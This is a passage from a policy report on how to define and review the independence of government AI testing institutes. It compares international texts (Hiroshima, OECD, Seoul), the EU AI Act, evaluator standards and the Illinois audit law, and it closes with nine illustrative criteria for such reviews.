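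The INTOSAI principles are better suited to relations with ministers. A rule on tenure would have applied to the rapid turnover of CAISI's directors, and a rule on publication to the reported pause in its public reports. An ordinary statute, with no constitutional amendment, could cover a testing institute's budget, its right to publish, and the appointment and removal of its head. The rules for inspection bodies other than type A would help with relations with the parent department, which would have to keep the testers separate from colleagues who promote the AI industry or buy its products.

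A reviewer shouldn't rely on the laboratory standard alone to judge an AI institute's control over publication. The standard's confidentiality rules give the customer a strong say, and it isn't obvious who the institute's customer is. Beyond what the institute announced in advance, the main say over what becomes public would belong to the company being tested if the customer is the developer, or to ministers if it is the government department that pays for the test. An institute could avoid this by stating in every access agreement that it will publish its main findings, but a developer that disliked the clause could refuse to sign. The auditors' freedom to decide what to publish and when is a better starting point, with an exception for details that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system.

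Neither model deals well with access. The laboratory standard works because the manufacturer wants the test, often because it can't sell the helmet without one, and a sceptical laboratory can buy the helmet in a shop once it is on sale. The auditors' principles work because the law opens the government's files. An institute that wants to test an unreleased model has no shop to go to and no law to rely on. (With open weights the difficulty disappears, and the laboratory standard fits quite well.)

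Every voluntary institute would fail the INTOSAI principle on access, just as it would fail the banking standard's requirements on powers. The laboratory standard is more flexible, since an institute could list a developer's power to withdraw as a risk to its impartiality and explain how it minimises that risk. A commercial laboratory that can't manage a conflict of interest can, as a last resort, turn down the job and let another laboratory do it. But if an AI institute turned down a model because the institute depended too heavily on the developer, the model might reach the public without any government test.

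## What the Hiroshima Process, the OECD and the Seoul commitments could supply

Governments have agreed on several international texts on advanced AI. If one of them contained usable wording on testers' independence, reviewers could hold a government to something it had already accepted, as nuclear and bank reviewers do. The main candidates come from the Group of Seven (G7), the OECD, and the AI summit that Britain and South Korea held in Seoul in May 2024.

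### The Hiroshima code of conduct

Japan launched the Hiroshima Process in 2023 as chair of the G7, whose members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The process produced 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct that turns them into more detailed actions. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a reference page from a Washington research group, describes both as voluntary. The leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the two texts and promised to review and update them as the technology changed.

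The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for developers. Its first action is to look for risks using "diverse internal and independent external testing measures". It recommends testing in secure environments and at several points in a model's life, particularly before release, with attention to seven kinds of risk, from help with biological weapons to models that copy themselves. But the code doesn't explain what makes external testing independent.

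Developers can therefore decide for themselves what "independent" means. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, covers Google DeepMind's use of outside testers. The testers were independent in that they chose their own methods, and the company paid them for their time. Company staff then received all their analyses and raw data, made the final judgement on how serious the problems were and wrote internal reports. Letting testers choose their methods is valuable, because a developer that sets the questions can avoid the awkward ones. But the arrangement could satisfy the code even though the company had the final say on severity.

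The code also asks developers to publish details of their safety evaluations and to share evaluation reports with public authorities "as appropriate". An AI institute would welcome both, but neither gives it a right to test developers' systems.

### What developers report

When the code was issued in 2023, it included no way to check whether developers followed it. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports that the G7 governments promised to work on one and, in 2024, under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD to find a suitable method. The result was a voluntary questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* dates the questionnaire's launch to February 2025.

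The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions. One was whether an organisation used "external independent expertise" to identify and assess risks, and if so how. None covered who paid the experts, whether they could publish without permission or who could change their reports.

The answers gave correspondingly little detail. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) named the American and British institutes and two private testers, METR and Apollo, as outside assessors. It said the company reported their findings "where possible and relevant", but didn't explain who decided what was relevant or on what terms the assessors had worked. Anthropic's answer, which the OECD also published, referred readers to the company's website.

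By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 35 of them that year. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported more than once, but Meta and xAI, which both build leading models, had not reported. Other reports came from the Paris public transport operator and a preparatory school in South Korea, which have no unreleased frontier models for an institute to test.

A second version of the questionnaire followed on 28 May 2026, during a G7 ministerial meeting in Paris. It has separate tracks for organisations that build models, those that build applications and those that use AI, and it covers newer technology such as AI agents. The OECD (2026) wanted it to attract more participants, especially small companies. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it by the launch, including the French developer Mistral AI, whose report had not appeared by the end of November. None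 of the changes the OECD announced concerned the independence of outside testers.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm only that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess the substance of the answers. If a developer wrote that an independent laboratory had tested its model, when the laboratory was its own subsidiary, the OECD would publish the answer. It could later remove the developer from its list of participants for giving inaccurate information, but somebody else would first have to discover the inaccuracy.

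Participants would probably resist anything stricter. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first 20 reports, found that the answers were sometimes hard to compare. But participants strongly objected to any ranking, which they thought could penalise honesty and discourage others from reporting. Nuclear reviewers avoid grading regulators for much the same reasons, but they do at least examine the evidence.

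The OECD could make the reports more useful by expanding the question on outside expertise to cover who paid each tester, who saw the draft findings and whether the tester was free to publish. An institute that had signed the same access agreement could then confirm or dispute the developer's description. This would help in judging independence from developers, but a questionnaire for companies would not show whether a minister had interfered with an institute.

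### The OECD's AI Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers updated in 2024, contains the AI Principles. Five are for everyone involved with AI systems, and five are recommendations to governments. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed them by the time of the update. An OECD recommendation isn't legally binding, but governments that adhere to one are expected to do their best to carry it out.

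The OECD AI Principles don't mention outside testers or use the word "independent". The most relevant recommendations are for governments to review their "assessment mechanisms" for AI and to promote global technical standards.

It is reasonable to read the principles as already covering AI institutes, but this would do little for the institutes' independence. The principles apply to "AI actors", meaning those who play an active part in the life of an AI system, and the OECD's list of stages in that life includes testing and evaluation. An institute that tests a model before release might well qualify, and would then share the duties of transparency and accountability as far as these suited its role. Those duties concern how AI systems behave and what people can find out about them, so they would not protect an institute from a developer or minister who disliked its findings.

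The instructions at the end of the recommendation are more promising. They require the OECD's Digital Policy Committee to keep developing practical guidance on the principles as new policy priorities arise, and to report back by May 2029, within five years of the latest revision. The committee could reasonably treat guidance on government testing bodies as part of this job, and governments wouldn't have to reopen the principles.

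### The Seoul texts

The Seoul summit produced several texts for governments and one for companies, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more joined later.

Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, companies assessing risks should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by "independent third-party evaluators, their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters.

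Anthropic and OpenAI are American, so the British institute doesn't count as part of their home government under this wording. They could treat it as an independent third-party evaluator, since the text doesn't define the term. Otherwise it would have to be one of the "other bodies", and the American government would decide whether it was appropriate. When the White House asked American developers in autumn 2026 to hold new models back from the British testers, a company could have agreed without breaking this commitment.

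The companies also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks and in checking whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A company can keep this promise by saying that outsiders take no part, or by describing a tester's role without saying who paid the tester.

The signatories had to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published policies, so the commitments had some effect. But they created no body to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and they let companies change their approach if they give public reasons. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development. It also praised Anthropic's promises of third-party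 audits and OpenAI's external testing. Outside groups can thus put some pressure on companies, but an index of developers doesn't assess the testers they use.

The government texts deal more directly with AI institutes. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, which supports the creation of AI safety institutes and other bodies, including supervisory ones. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed a separate statement. All ten members of the institutes' network signed it, including Kenya, which had not signed the leaders' declaration. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints the full set of texts.

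In their statement, the ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of advanced models that could pose severe risks. "Credible" is probably the most useful word in any of the Seoul texts. A reviewer could argue that an evaluation isn't credible if the developer or a minister can suppress it. The host government could reply that sound methods are enough to make it credible, and nothing else in the statement would settle the argument. The passage covers only models developed in the ministers' own countries, so it doesn't commit Britain to anything on the American models that its institute spends much of its time testing.

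The leaders also annexed a statement of intent on safety science, which led to the institutes' network. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) supports the second meaning of "credible" by calling for a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence". The signatories planned to exchange tests, share information on models and make their methods more compatible. They based their cooperation on openness, transparency and reciprocity, but these principles describe relations between governments. The statement has no criteria for the institutes' independence and no procedure for checking that the signatories do what they planned.

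### The OECD's advice on regulators

The OECD has written far more about independence in its work on regulators, which a different committee oversees. In the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Regulatory Policy and Governance* (2012), members agreed that regulators should make decisions "without conflict of interest, bias or improper influence". The annex advises governments to consider an independent agency in three situations:

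- The public wouldn't have confidence in the agency otherwise.
- The same rules apply to government bodies and private companies.
- The agency's decisions can have large economic effects on companies, so it needs protection to stay impartial.

An AI institute clearly fits the first. It arguably also fits the third, because a warning from government testers could drive away a developer's customers even if the institute can't stop the release. The second would apply if an institute tested a model that its own government had built or adapted. The annex also calls for regular external evaluation of each agency's performance, which none of the AI texts does for institutes.

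The OECD later gave more detailed advice. Its 2014 principles on the governance of regulators cover seven subjects, one of which is preventing undue influence. *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), which used a confidential survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries, concluded that independence takes more than institutional design. Its findings led to practical guidance, *Creating a Culture of Independence*. The summary of the guidance gives the example of an electricity company whose costs justify a price rise. Politicians may press the regulator to refuse the increase because it would be unpopular, while the company may lobby for a larger one.

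A confidential survey would also suit AI institutes. Staff might report anonymously that a developer had hinted at withdrawing its next model, even if they would never tell a visiting panel. At small institutes, the reviewers would have to make sure nobody could identify staff from their answers.

The OECD's *Governance of regulators* (2017), a set of slides, presents the guidance as a checklist of measures under five headings: role clarity, accountability and transparency, financing, leadership, and staff. Under each heading, the guidance separates "basic and necessary" measures from more ambitious ones. This distinction is worth copying because a single demanding standard can make very different bodies look equally poor, as the banking grades show. Two levels would let reviewers distinguish an institute that lacks basic protection from one that has it but could do better.

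The OECD drew on the experience of more than 80 regulators in its Network of Economic Regulators, which covers industries such as energy, water and telecommunications. It also reviews individual regulators on request. Its reviewers, joined by peers from foreign regulators, examine a regulator's role, resources, internal processes and results, and publish a report with recommendations. Ireland's energy and water regulator had its review published in 2018, and the country's Environmental Protection Agency followed in 2020. These reviews assess overall performance and don't grade independence, but a reviewer of an AI institute would need the same mix of documents, interviews and foreign experts.

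The OECD also gives advice on independence to bodies that aren't regulators. Its *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) recommends ways to make national audit offices independent in practice, and most of these offices can't give binding orders. Guidance on the independence of voluntary AI testers would therefore not be very new for the OECD.

### The texts compared

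| Text | For whom | Outside testing | Tester's independence | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Developers | "independent external testing measures" | Named but not defined | None at first; voluntary reports since 2025 |
| Hiroshima reporting framework (2025 version) | Developers and other AI organisations | A question on "external independent expertise" | No question on payment, editing or publication | OECD staff check eligibility and completeness only |
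| OECD AI Principles (2019, updated 2024) | "AI actors" and governments | Nothing on outside testers | Nothing | Periodic reports to the OECD Council on how governments carry out the principles |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Developers | "independent third-party evaluators", among others | Named but not defined | Companies publish their own frameworks |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | Governments | Support for AI safety institutes | Nothing | None |
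| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Mostly governments | "credible external evaluations" | At most implied by "credible" | None |
| Seoul statement of intent (2024) | Governments | Shared tests and compatible methods | Nothing | None |
| OECD recommendation on regulatory policy (2012) | Governments | Not about AI | No "conflict of interest, bias or improper influence" for regulators | Reports to the OECD Council; voluntary reviews of individual regulators |

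The AI texts include some promises by governments about testing, as well as provisions for developers. But none of them defines a tester's independence, and the three that call for "independent" outside testing or expertise are addressed to developers and other AI organisations. The OECD's texts on regulators deal directly with undue influence but don't cover AI, so someone would have to bring the two subjects together.

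### Who could adopt criteria and run reviews

The institutes' network has the right members and the best knowledge of testing. Its staff would know, for example, whether two days with a model is enough to find a dangerous ability. But its members would be writing the rules for judging themselves, and they would depend on one another for tests and information during the reviews. An institute whose government had stopped it from publishing would be in a weak position to support a criterion against such interference. The members also took 20 months to agree on their first guidance, which covered a much less sensitive subject.

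A standards organisation would bring more distance. ISO already has committees that write standards for laboratories and for AI, and accreditation bodies could check compliance. However, national delegations to these committees can include employees of the companies whose models the institutes test. ISO also sells its standards, so the public might have to pay to read the criteria. It would also be an odd choice to set rules for how a minister may dismiss the head of a public body. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has also held discussions on AI testing. The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* records a call for a faster route from research to standards, which suggests that AI standards are slow to develop.

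The G7 can move quickly when its leaders agree, as they did on the Hiroshima code, but it has no permanent staff and its priorities change each year with the chair. Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea belong to the institutes' network but not to the G7, and they might not welcome reviews under rules they had no part in writing.

The AI summits have included more countries but have been less steady. Britain and the United States, which run two of the leading institutes, declined to sign the main declaration in Paris in 2025. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies voluntarily promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The summits have no staff, and each host sets its own agenda.

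The United Nations has the widest membership of these political forums and is the only one where China has a permanent place. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's members must disclose financial and professional conflicts of interest, so the UN has at least accepted a rule on independence. But the rule applies to individual experts, and the panel summarises research without prescribing policy. More than 190 governments would be slow to agree on how far ministers may control their testers, and any agreement would probably be vague.

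That leaves the OECD, which seems the best of these choices. Seven of the network's ten members belong to it, and the European Union takes part in its work. Kenya and Singapore could adhere to a recommendation without becoming members. The OECD has a standing instruction to write guidance on AI, long experience studying undue influence on public bodies, and staff who organise reviews. It also publishes its recommendations for free.

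The OECD's record on AI is less encouraging, because under the Hiroshima framework it publishes companies' statements without verifying them. Ministers have mostly asked for this approach to continue. The OECD says that those in the Global Partnership on AI, which works through it, named wider participation in the framework among their priorities. Few OECD officials could judge a test for dangerous cyber abilities, so review teams would need members from the institutes as well as people who know regulators and audit offices. An institute's staff should not review a partner on which their own work depends.

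The American government could be the largest obstacle. OECD members adopt recommendations by mutual agreement, but an abstention doesn't block adoption, so the United States could stay out while the others adopted the criteria. The criteria would lose much of their value without the United States, because most of the leading developers are American and the British institute's access depends partly on Washington's goodwill. Reviewers could still examine how the British institute handles that dependence.

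A government could invite the OECD to review one institute before there is a full recommendation, using the guidance for regulators with extra questions on voluntary access. Japan would be a plausible first host because it started the Hiroshima Process and has already opened its nuclear regulator to foreign reviewers three times.

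## Rules that already define independence for AI evaluators

The Hiroshima and Seoul texts call for independent testers without defining independence. European law, an American state law and the evaluators' own standards do define it. These rules are mostly meant for private assessors, but a reviewer of a government institute could still use parts of them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has different independence rules for different bodies. Article 70 requires the national authorities that enforce the Act to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and requires governments to give them adequate money and staff. It doesn't say who may dismiss an authority's head or on what grounds, so reviewers have about as much room for judgement as they do with the nuclear phrase "effectively independent".

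The Act is stricter about AI used by police, border guards and courts. Governments must assign supervision of these uses to a data protection authority or to a body that meets the same conditions. EU data protection law forbids members of these authorities from taking instructions from anyone. A government may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the job.

Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a national authority has approved to check certain high-risk AI systems before sale. Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires them to be independent of the system's developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Their managers and assessors may not help to design or market high-risk systems, or sell advice that would compromise their judgement. A notified body may still use a system it has assessed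 if it needs that system for its own operations. A similar exception would help AI institutes inside government departments that use commercial models.

Article 68 creates a scientific panel that advises on general-purpose models and can warn the Commission about dangerous ones. Its members must be independent of every AI developer, publish a declaration of interests, and neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. This includes ministers and the Commission, although the Commission chooses the members and decides whether to renew their terms.

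Article 92 lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, provided they meet the panel's criteria. The Act mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. In April, commenting on draft procedural rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed wording that would add the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. These experts would be in a much stronger position than testers who rely on voluntary access, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

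The rules on national authorities, notified bodies and the panel have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to evaluate models since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* confirms that these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. There will therefore be little evidence for some time of how well the independence rules for notified bodies work. Those rules also don't apply to tests of general-purpose models, which are most of what AI institutes do.

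### The code of practice

A developer can use the EU's 2025 code of practice to show that it complies with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign this chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test a new model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they search early and find no one qualified. To qualify, evaluators must have expertise and good information security, and promise to protect commercial secrets.

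The code also covers evaluators who study a model after its release. Developers have to give them free access (Fortune, 2026). Developers may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find. They can ask evaluators to hold back a finding, but normally for no more than 30 business days. A longer delay is acceptable only in exceptional cases where publication would make the danger materially worse.

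These clauses are among the most useful in any of the texts because they turn a general idea of independence into facts a reviewer can check, such as when an evaluator notified the developer and when the finding appeared. The ban on retaliation would help a government institute less, because it doesn't clearly oblige a developer to offer the same evaluator its next unreleased model.

### The Council of Europe convention

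The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. Article 26 requires each party to have one or more mechanisms for overseeing compliance. These must work "independently and impartially" and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources.

An AI institute would fall under this article only if its government made it responsible for overseeing compliance with the treaty. Most of an institute's tests, such as those that check whether a model would help with cyberattacks, have a different purpose. The article also doesn't explain independence further.

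The treaty wasn't in force by the summer of 2026. It needs five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe, and only the European Union, which isn't a member state, had ratified it. The EU did so on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later.

### What evaluators require of themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum published its AEF-1 standard in 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises it as a set of minimum conditions for a single evaluation. Evaluators need enough access, computing power and time. They must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally they can also examine its internal workings. They must control the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented. Their payment may not depend on the findings, and they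 must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer.

SecureBio, which tests what AI models can do in biology, helped write AEF-1 and has published its own way of applying it. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and reports whether they did. Developers see the report early so they can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio leaves something out, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. That last practice would suit a government institute, which has to keep more secrets than most private evaluators.

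*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system, in which private auditors would examine whole companies as well as their models. It defines four levels of assurance, with stricter independence rules at the higher levels. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditors do | Who may audit | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
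| 1 | Test a system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | A single organisation that discloses its conflicts of interest | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Gather direct evidence over several months and repeat some of the company's own tests | Accredited auditors with several sources of revenue, disclosed terms, and waiting periods for staff who move to or from developers | $1 million or more |
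| 3 | Monitor the company for years, with authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors whose pay comes from a source other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Look continuously for deliberate deception, with unannounced inspections | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors can work at the first level now. Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only with significant early investment.

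The levels are a good way to tell readers how much confidence to place in a result. They fit government institutes less well because each level combines separate matters, such as access and payment, and an institute can be at a different level for each. An institute that had a model for two weeks would be at the first level for access, but it would already meet the third level's rule on payment because taxpayers fund it. If a reviewer gave the institute one overall level, readers couldn't tell which part was weak.

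Brundage and colleagues go beyond the usual ban on fees that depend on the result. They want alternatives to payment by the audited company, because even an auditor on a fixed fee may hope that the company will hire it again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explores one alternative, a fund that collects money and pays the evaluators. Taxes already fund AI institutes in a similar way, though the institutes also hope that companies will invite them back.

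Under the rules on financial interests, the lead auditor may not hold direct shares in the company under audit, while other team members must at least disclose theirs. The rules don't ban shareholding for the whole team because many experts own shares in AI companies, and a complete ban might leave too few of them to do the work. A government institute that hires from AI companies could make the same distinction for its own staff.

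*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that, if a company withholds access to something without adequate justification, auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as established practice in other kinds of assurance allows. A voluntary tester could do this without any legal power, provided it was free to publish the refusal.

Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more business if audits became normal. This gives those co-authors a reason to favour auditing in general, though not obviously to favour strict rules on how auditors are paid.

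### American state laws

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must then hire an outside auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

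Under the Illinois bill, the auditor checks whether the developer follows the law and its own published safety framework, rather than running new tests on its models. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor counts as independent only if it and the developer have no financial interest in each other apart from payment for the audit, and the payment does not depend on the result.

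The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May version that legislators revised again before the final vote, would give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted ones. But the developer could require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and could restrict note-taking. The developer would publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It could remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it described what it had removed and why.

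These terms put a lot of trust in the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records can undermine the evaluator's independence. The restrictions have a legitimate purpose, since stolen model weights could do great harm. Still, an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes six months later.

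California's governor has signed one bill on how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and another that creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. A draft bill in Congress would require the federal government to license the organisations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). Another federal bill would override new state rules on audits, but it had not advanced as of September (MLex, 2026).

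### Free credits and a right of review

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator free credits to run its models, and the evaluator agrees to let the developer review the report before publication. Both arrangements are realistic. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations, research and engineering, and says so on its website.

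The table shows how each set of rules would treat the evaluator. For Illinois, it uses the May amendment.

| Rules | Free credits | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, notified bodies | Silent, but the evaluator must be independent of the developer | Silent |
| AI Act, scientific panel and appointed experts | Silent, but members must be independent of all developers and declare their interests | Silent on review; forbids taking instructions |
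| EU code of practice | Requires free access for evaluators who study released models | Allows a short delay but no veto |
| Council of Europe convention | Silent | Silent |
| AEF-1 | Allows them if the evaluator discloses them and they don't depend on the results | Allows it if the evaluator keeps control of how it presents the results |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Allows computing power for the audit; from level 3, forbids payment by the company | Allows the company to correct errors and respond, with its comments on record |
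| Illinois | Silent; forbids financial interests other than payment for the audit | Allows more than review, because the developer publishes and redacts the report |

None of these rules clearly forbids the credits. Those that mention computing power mostly treat it as something evaluators need. This is sensible, because testing a model thoroughly can mean running it many thousands of times, and an evaluator that had to pay full price might stop too early.

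The answer is less clear if the evaluator also uses the credits for its own research and programming. Credits used only to test the developer's model are like the free sample that a manufacturer sends to a laboratory, but these also save the evaluator money, which makes them more like a grant. They might give an Illinois auditor a forbidden financial interest, and they might count as payment from the company, which the third level in *Frontier AI Auditing* rules out, but neither text settles the point.

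Counting a developer's credits as income can change whether an evaluator is judged independent. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of their annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit because they have so few possible clients. Suppose a charity receives $10 million a year in donations from others and credits worth $2 million from one developer. The developer supplies none of the charity's income if only cash counts, but about 17 per cent if the credits count too, which exceeds both of the financial auditors' limits.

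The amount of credits may matter less than whether the developer can withdraw them. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. By this test, even a small gift could be a problem if the evaluator's main project depended on it. A fixed allocation that the developer couldn't cancel would be safer than a larger one that it could cancel.

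The rules on the right of review differ mainly in what the developer may do after reading the draft. The developer might point out that the evaluator tested an outdated version of the model, and correcting this benefits everyone. But it might also ask the evaluator to change "the safeguards failed" to "the safeguards could be improved". AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing* would let the evaluator refuse. The May version of the Illinois bill wouldn't let the developer rewrite the sentence either, but the developer would be the first to decide whether the sentence revealed a trade secret.

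A reviewer could therefore reach different verdicts on the same evaluator, depending on the rules applied. The evaluator could satisfy AEF-1 by disclosing everything but still fall short of the third level in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and whether it counts as independent in Illinois could remain unresolved.

### Why the rules don't add up to a benchmark

The AI Act has the greatest legal force, but it covers only two of the ten members of the institutes' network, France and the European Union. Article 70 may not apply to France's AI institute, because France doesn't have to make the institute one of the national authorities that the article covers. The EU AI Office is part of the Commission, which the EU treaties require to be independent of governments, but the Act's own independence rules apply to national authorities, notified bodies and outside experts. The office is also responsible for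 promoting AI innovation in Europe, and those rules don't require a reviewer to check whether that conflicts with testing models.

Contracts can be more precise than laws, since an evaluator and a developer can agree on the exact number of days for review. But developers negotiate each contract separately and usually keep the terms confidential, so a reviewer can't easily compare one institute's agreement with another's. A contract also binds only the parties that sign it, so the British institute could obtain excellent terms from an American developer and still lose access if the White House asked the developer to wait.

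Evaluators anywhere can adopt AEF-1, and a government institute could already follow most of it. However, AEF-1 only sets conditions for individual evaluations, so an institute could meet them in one test and lose access before the next. Adan and colleagues designed their framework to fill this gap by assessing whether an evaluator can choose what to evaluate, publish its findings and continue its work without anyone's permission.

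They applied it to the network's joint tests and found a form of dependence that the other rules miss. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. An institute in that position may be free of pressure from developers but unable to check its partners' results.

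Adan and colleagues define independence as freedom from undue influence by developers and by whoever supplies the computing power and other resources. This definition would cover a minister who blocks a report only if the ministry also supplied the resources, as it usually does for an AI institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that auditors should be free of political influence. Its main safeguard is an international body that would oversee private auditors, and several governments could appoint and remove its board members. The body is modelled on the board that oversees auditors of American companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission removed that board's chairman in 2021, months after a change of president.

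None of these rules would have barred the instruction CAISI reportedly received in June 2026 to pause its public reports. The European rules don't apply to CAISI, the Illinois law covers auditors that developers hire, and AEF-1 binds only evaluators that choose to adopt it.

No government has agreed to a list of the best existing clauses. A good list could combine the scientific panel's ban on instructions, the code's limit on delays, SecureBio's notes on omissions and the stricter rules on payment, but each government could propose a different selection that its own institute already satisfied.

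## Writing the criteria and applying them to two institutes

One way to stop governments from picking clauses that their own institutes already satisfy is to write the criteria first and take each from a standard that public bodies or auditors already use. The nine criteria below are only an illustration. No government or standards organisation has adopted them, and another author could reasonably choose more or fewer.

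| Criterion | Question | Acceptable evidence | What counts as failure | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Does a law give the institute its job? | A statute that sets out its duties | Ministers can abolish or move it by announcement | Mexico Declaration; Basel Principle 2 |
| Head | Is the head safe from dismissal over an unwelcome finding? | A minimum term and published grounds for removal | Dismissal at will | Basel Principle 2 |
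| Funding | Does the institute have enough money, from a source no developer controls? | Budgets and a list of gifts and free credits | Important tests dropped for lack of money, or main work that relies on gifts a developer can withdraw | Basel Principle 2; AEF-1 |
| Staff | Could an official gain by pleasing a developer? | Rules on shares, former employers and next jobs, with yearly figures on moves | No such rules, or officials who test the models of a company they own shares in | GSR Part 1, Requirement 17; *Frontier AI Auditing* |
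| Secure access | Would the institute get the next model after an unwelcome report? | A law, or agreements with a fixed term and a notice period; a list of refusals | Access can stop without notice, or did so in the past year | Mexico Declaration, adapted |
| Choice of tests | Does the institute decide what to test and how? | A work plan that records who asked for each test | A developer or minister can veto a test | Mexico Declaration; AEF-1 |
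| Publication | Can the institute publish its main findings without permission? | Publication clauses in access agreements; dates of drafts and final reports | An outsider can block a report for reasons other than dangerous details | Mexico Declaration; EU code of practice |
| Separation from promotion | Does anyone in charge of testing also promote the AI industry? | Organisation charts and job descriptions | The institute, its head or its minister does both | Convention on Nuclear Safety; GSR Part 1 |
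| Accountability | Can legislators and the public find out what the institute does? | Annual reports, hearings and replies to questions | No regular report, or questions from legislators left unanswered | Basel Principle 2; Mexico Declaration |

The access criterion is based on auditors' legal right to records, but it is less strict because no voluntary institute could match that right. An institute can also meet it through a good agreement with a developer. For example, the developer might promise to provide each new model four weeks before release for the next two years, and to give 60 days' written notice if it wants to leave. It could still leave, but outsiders could see when it gave notice and what the institute had published shortly before.

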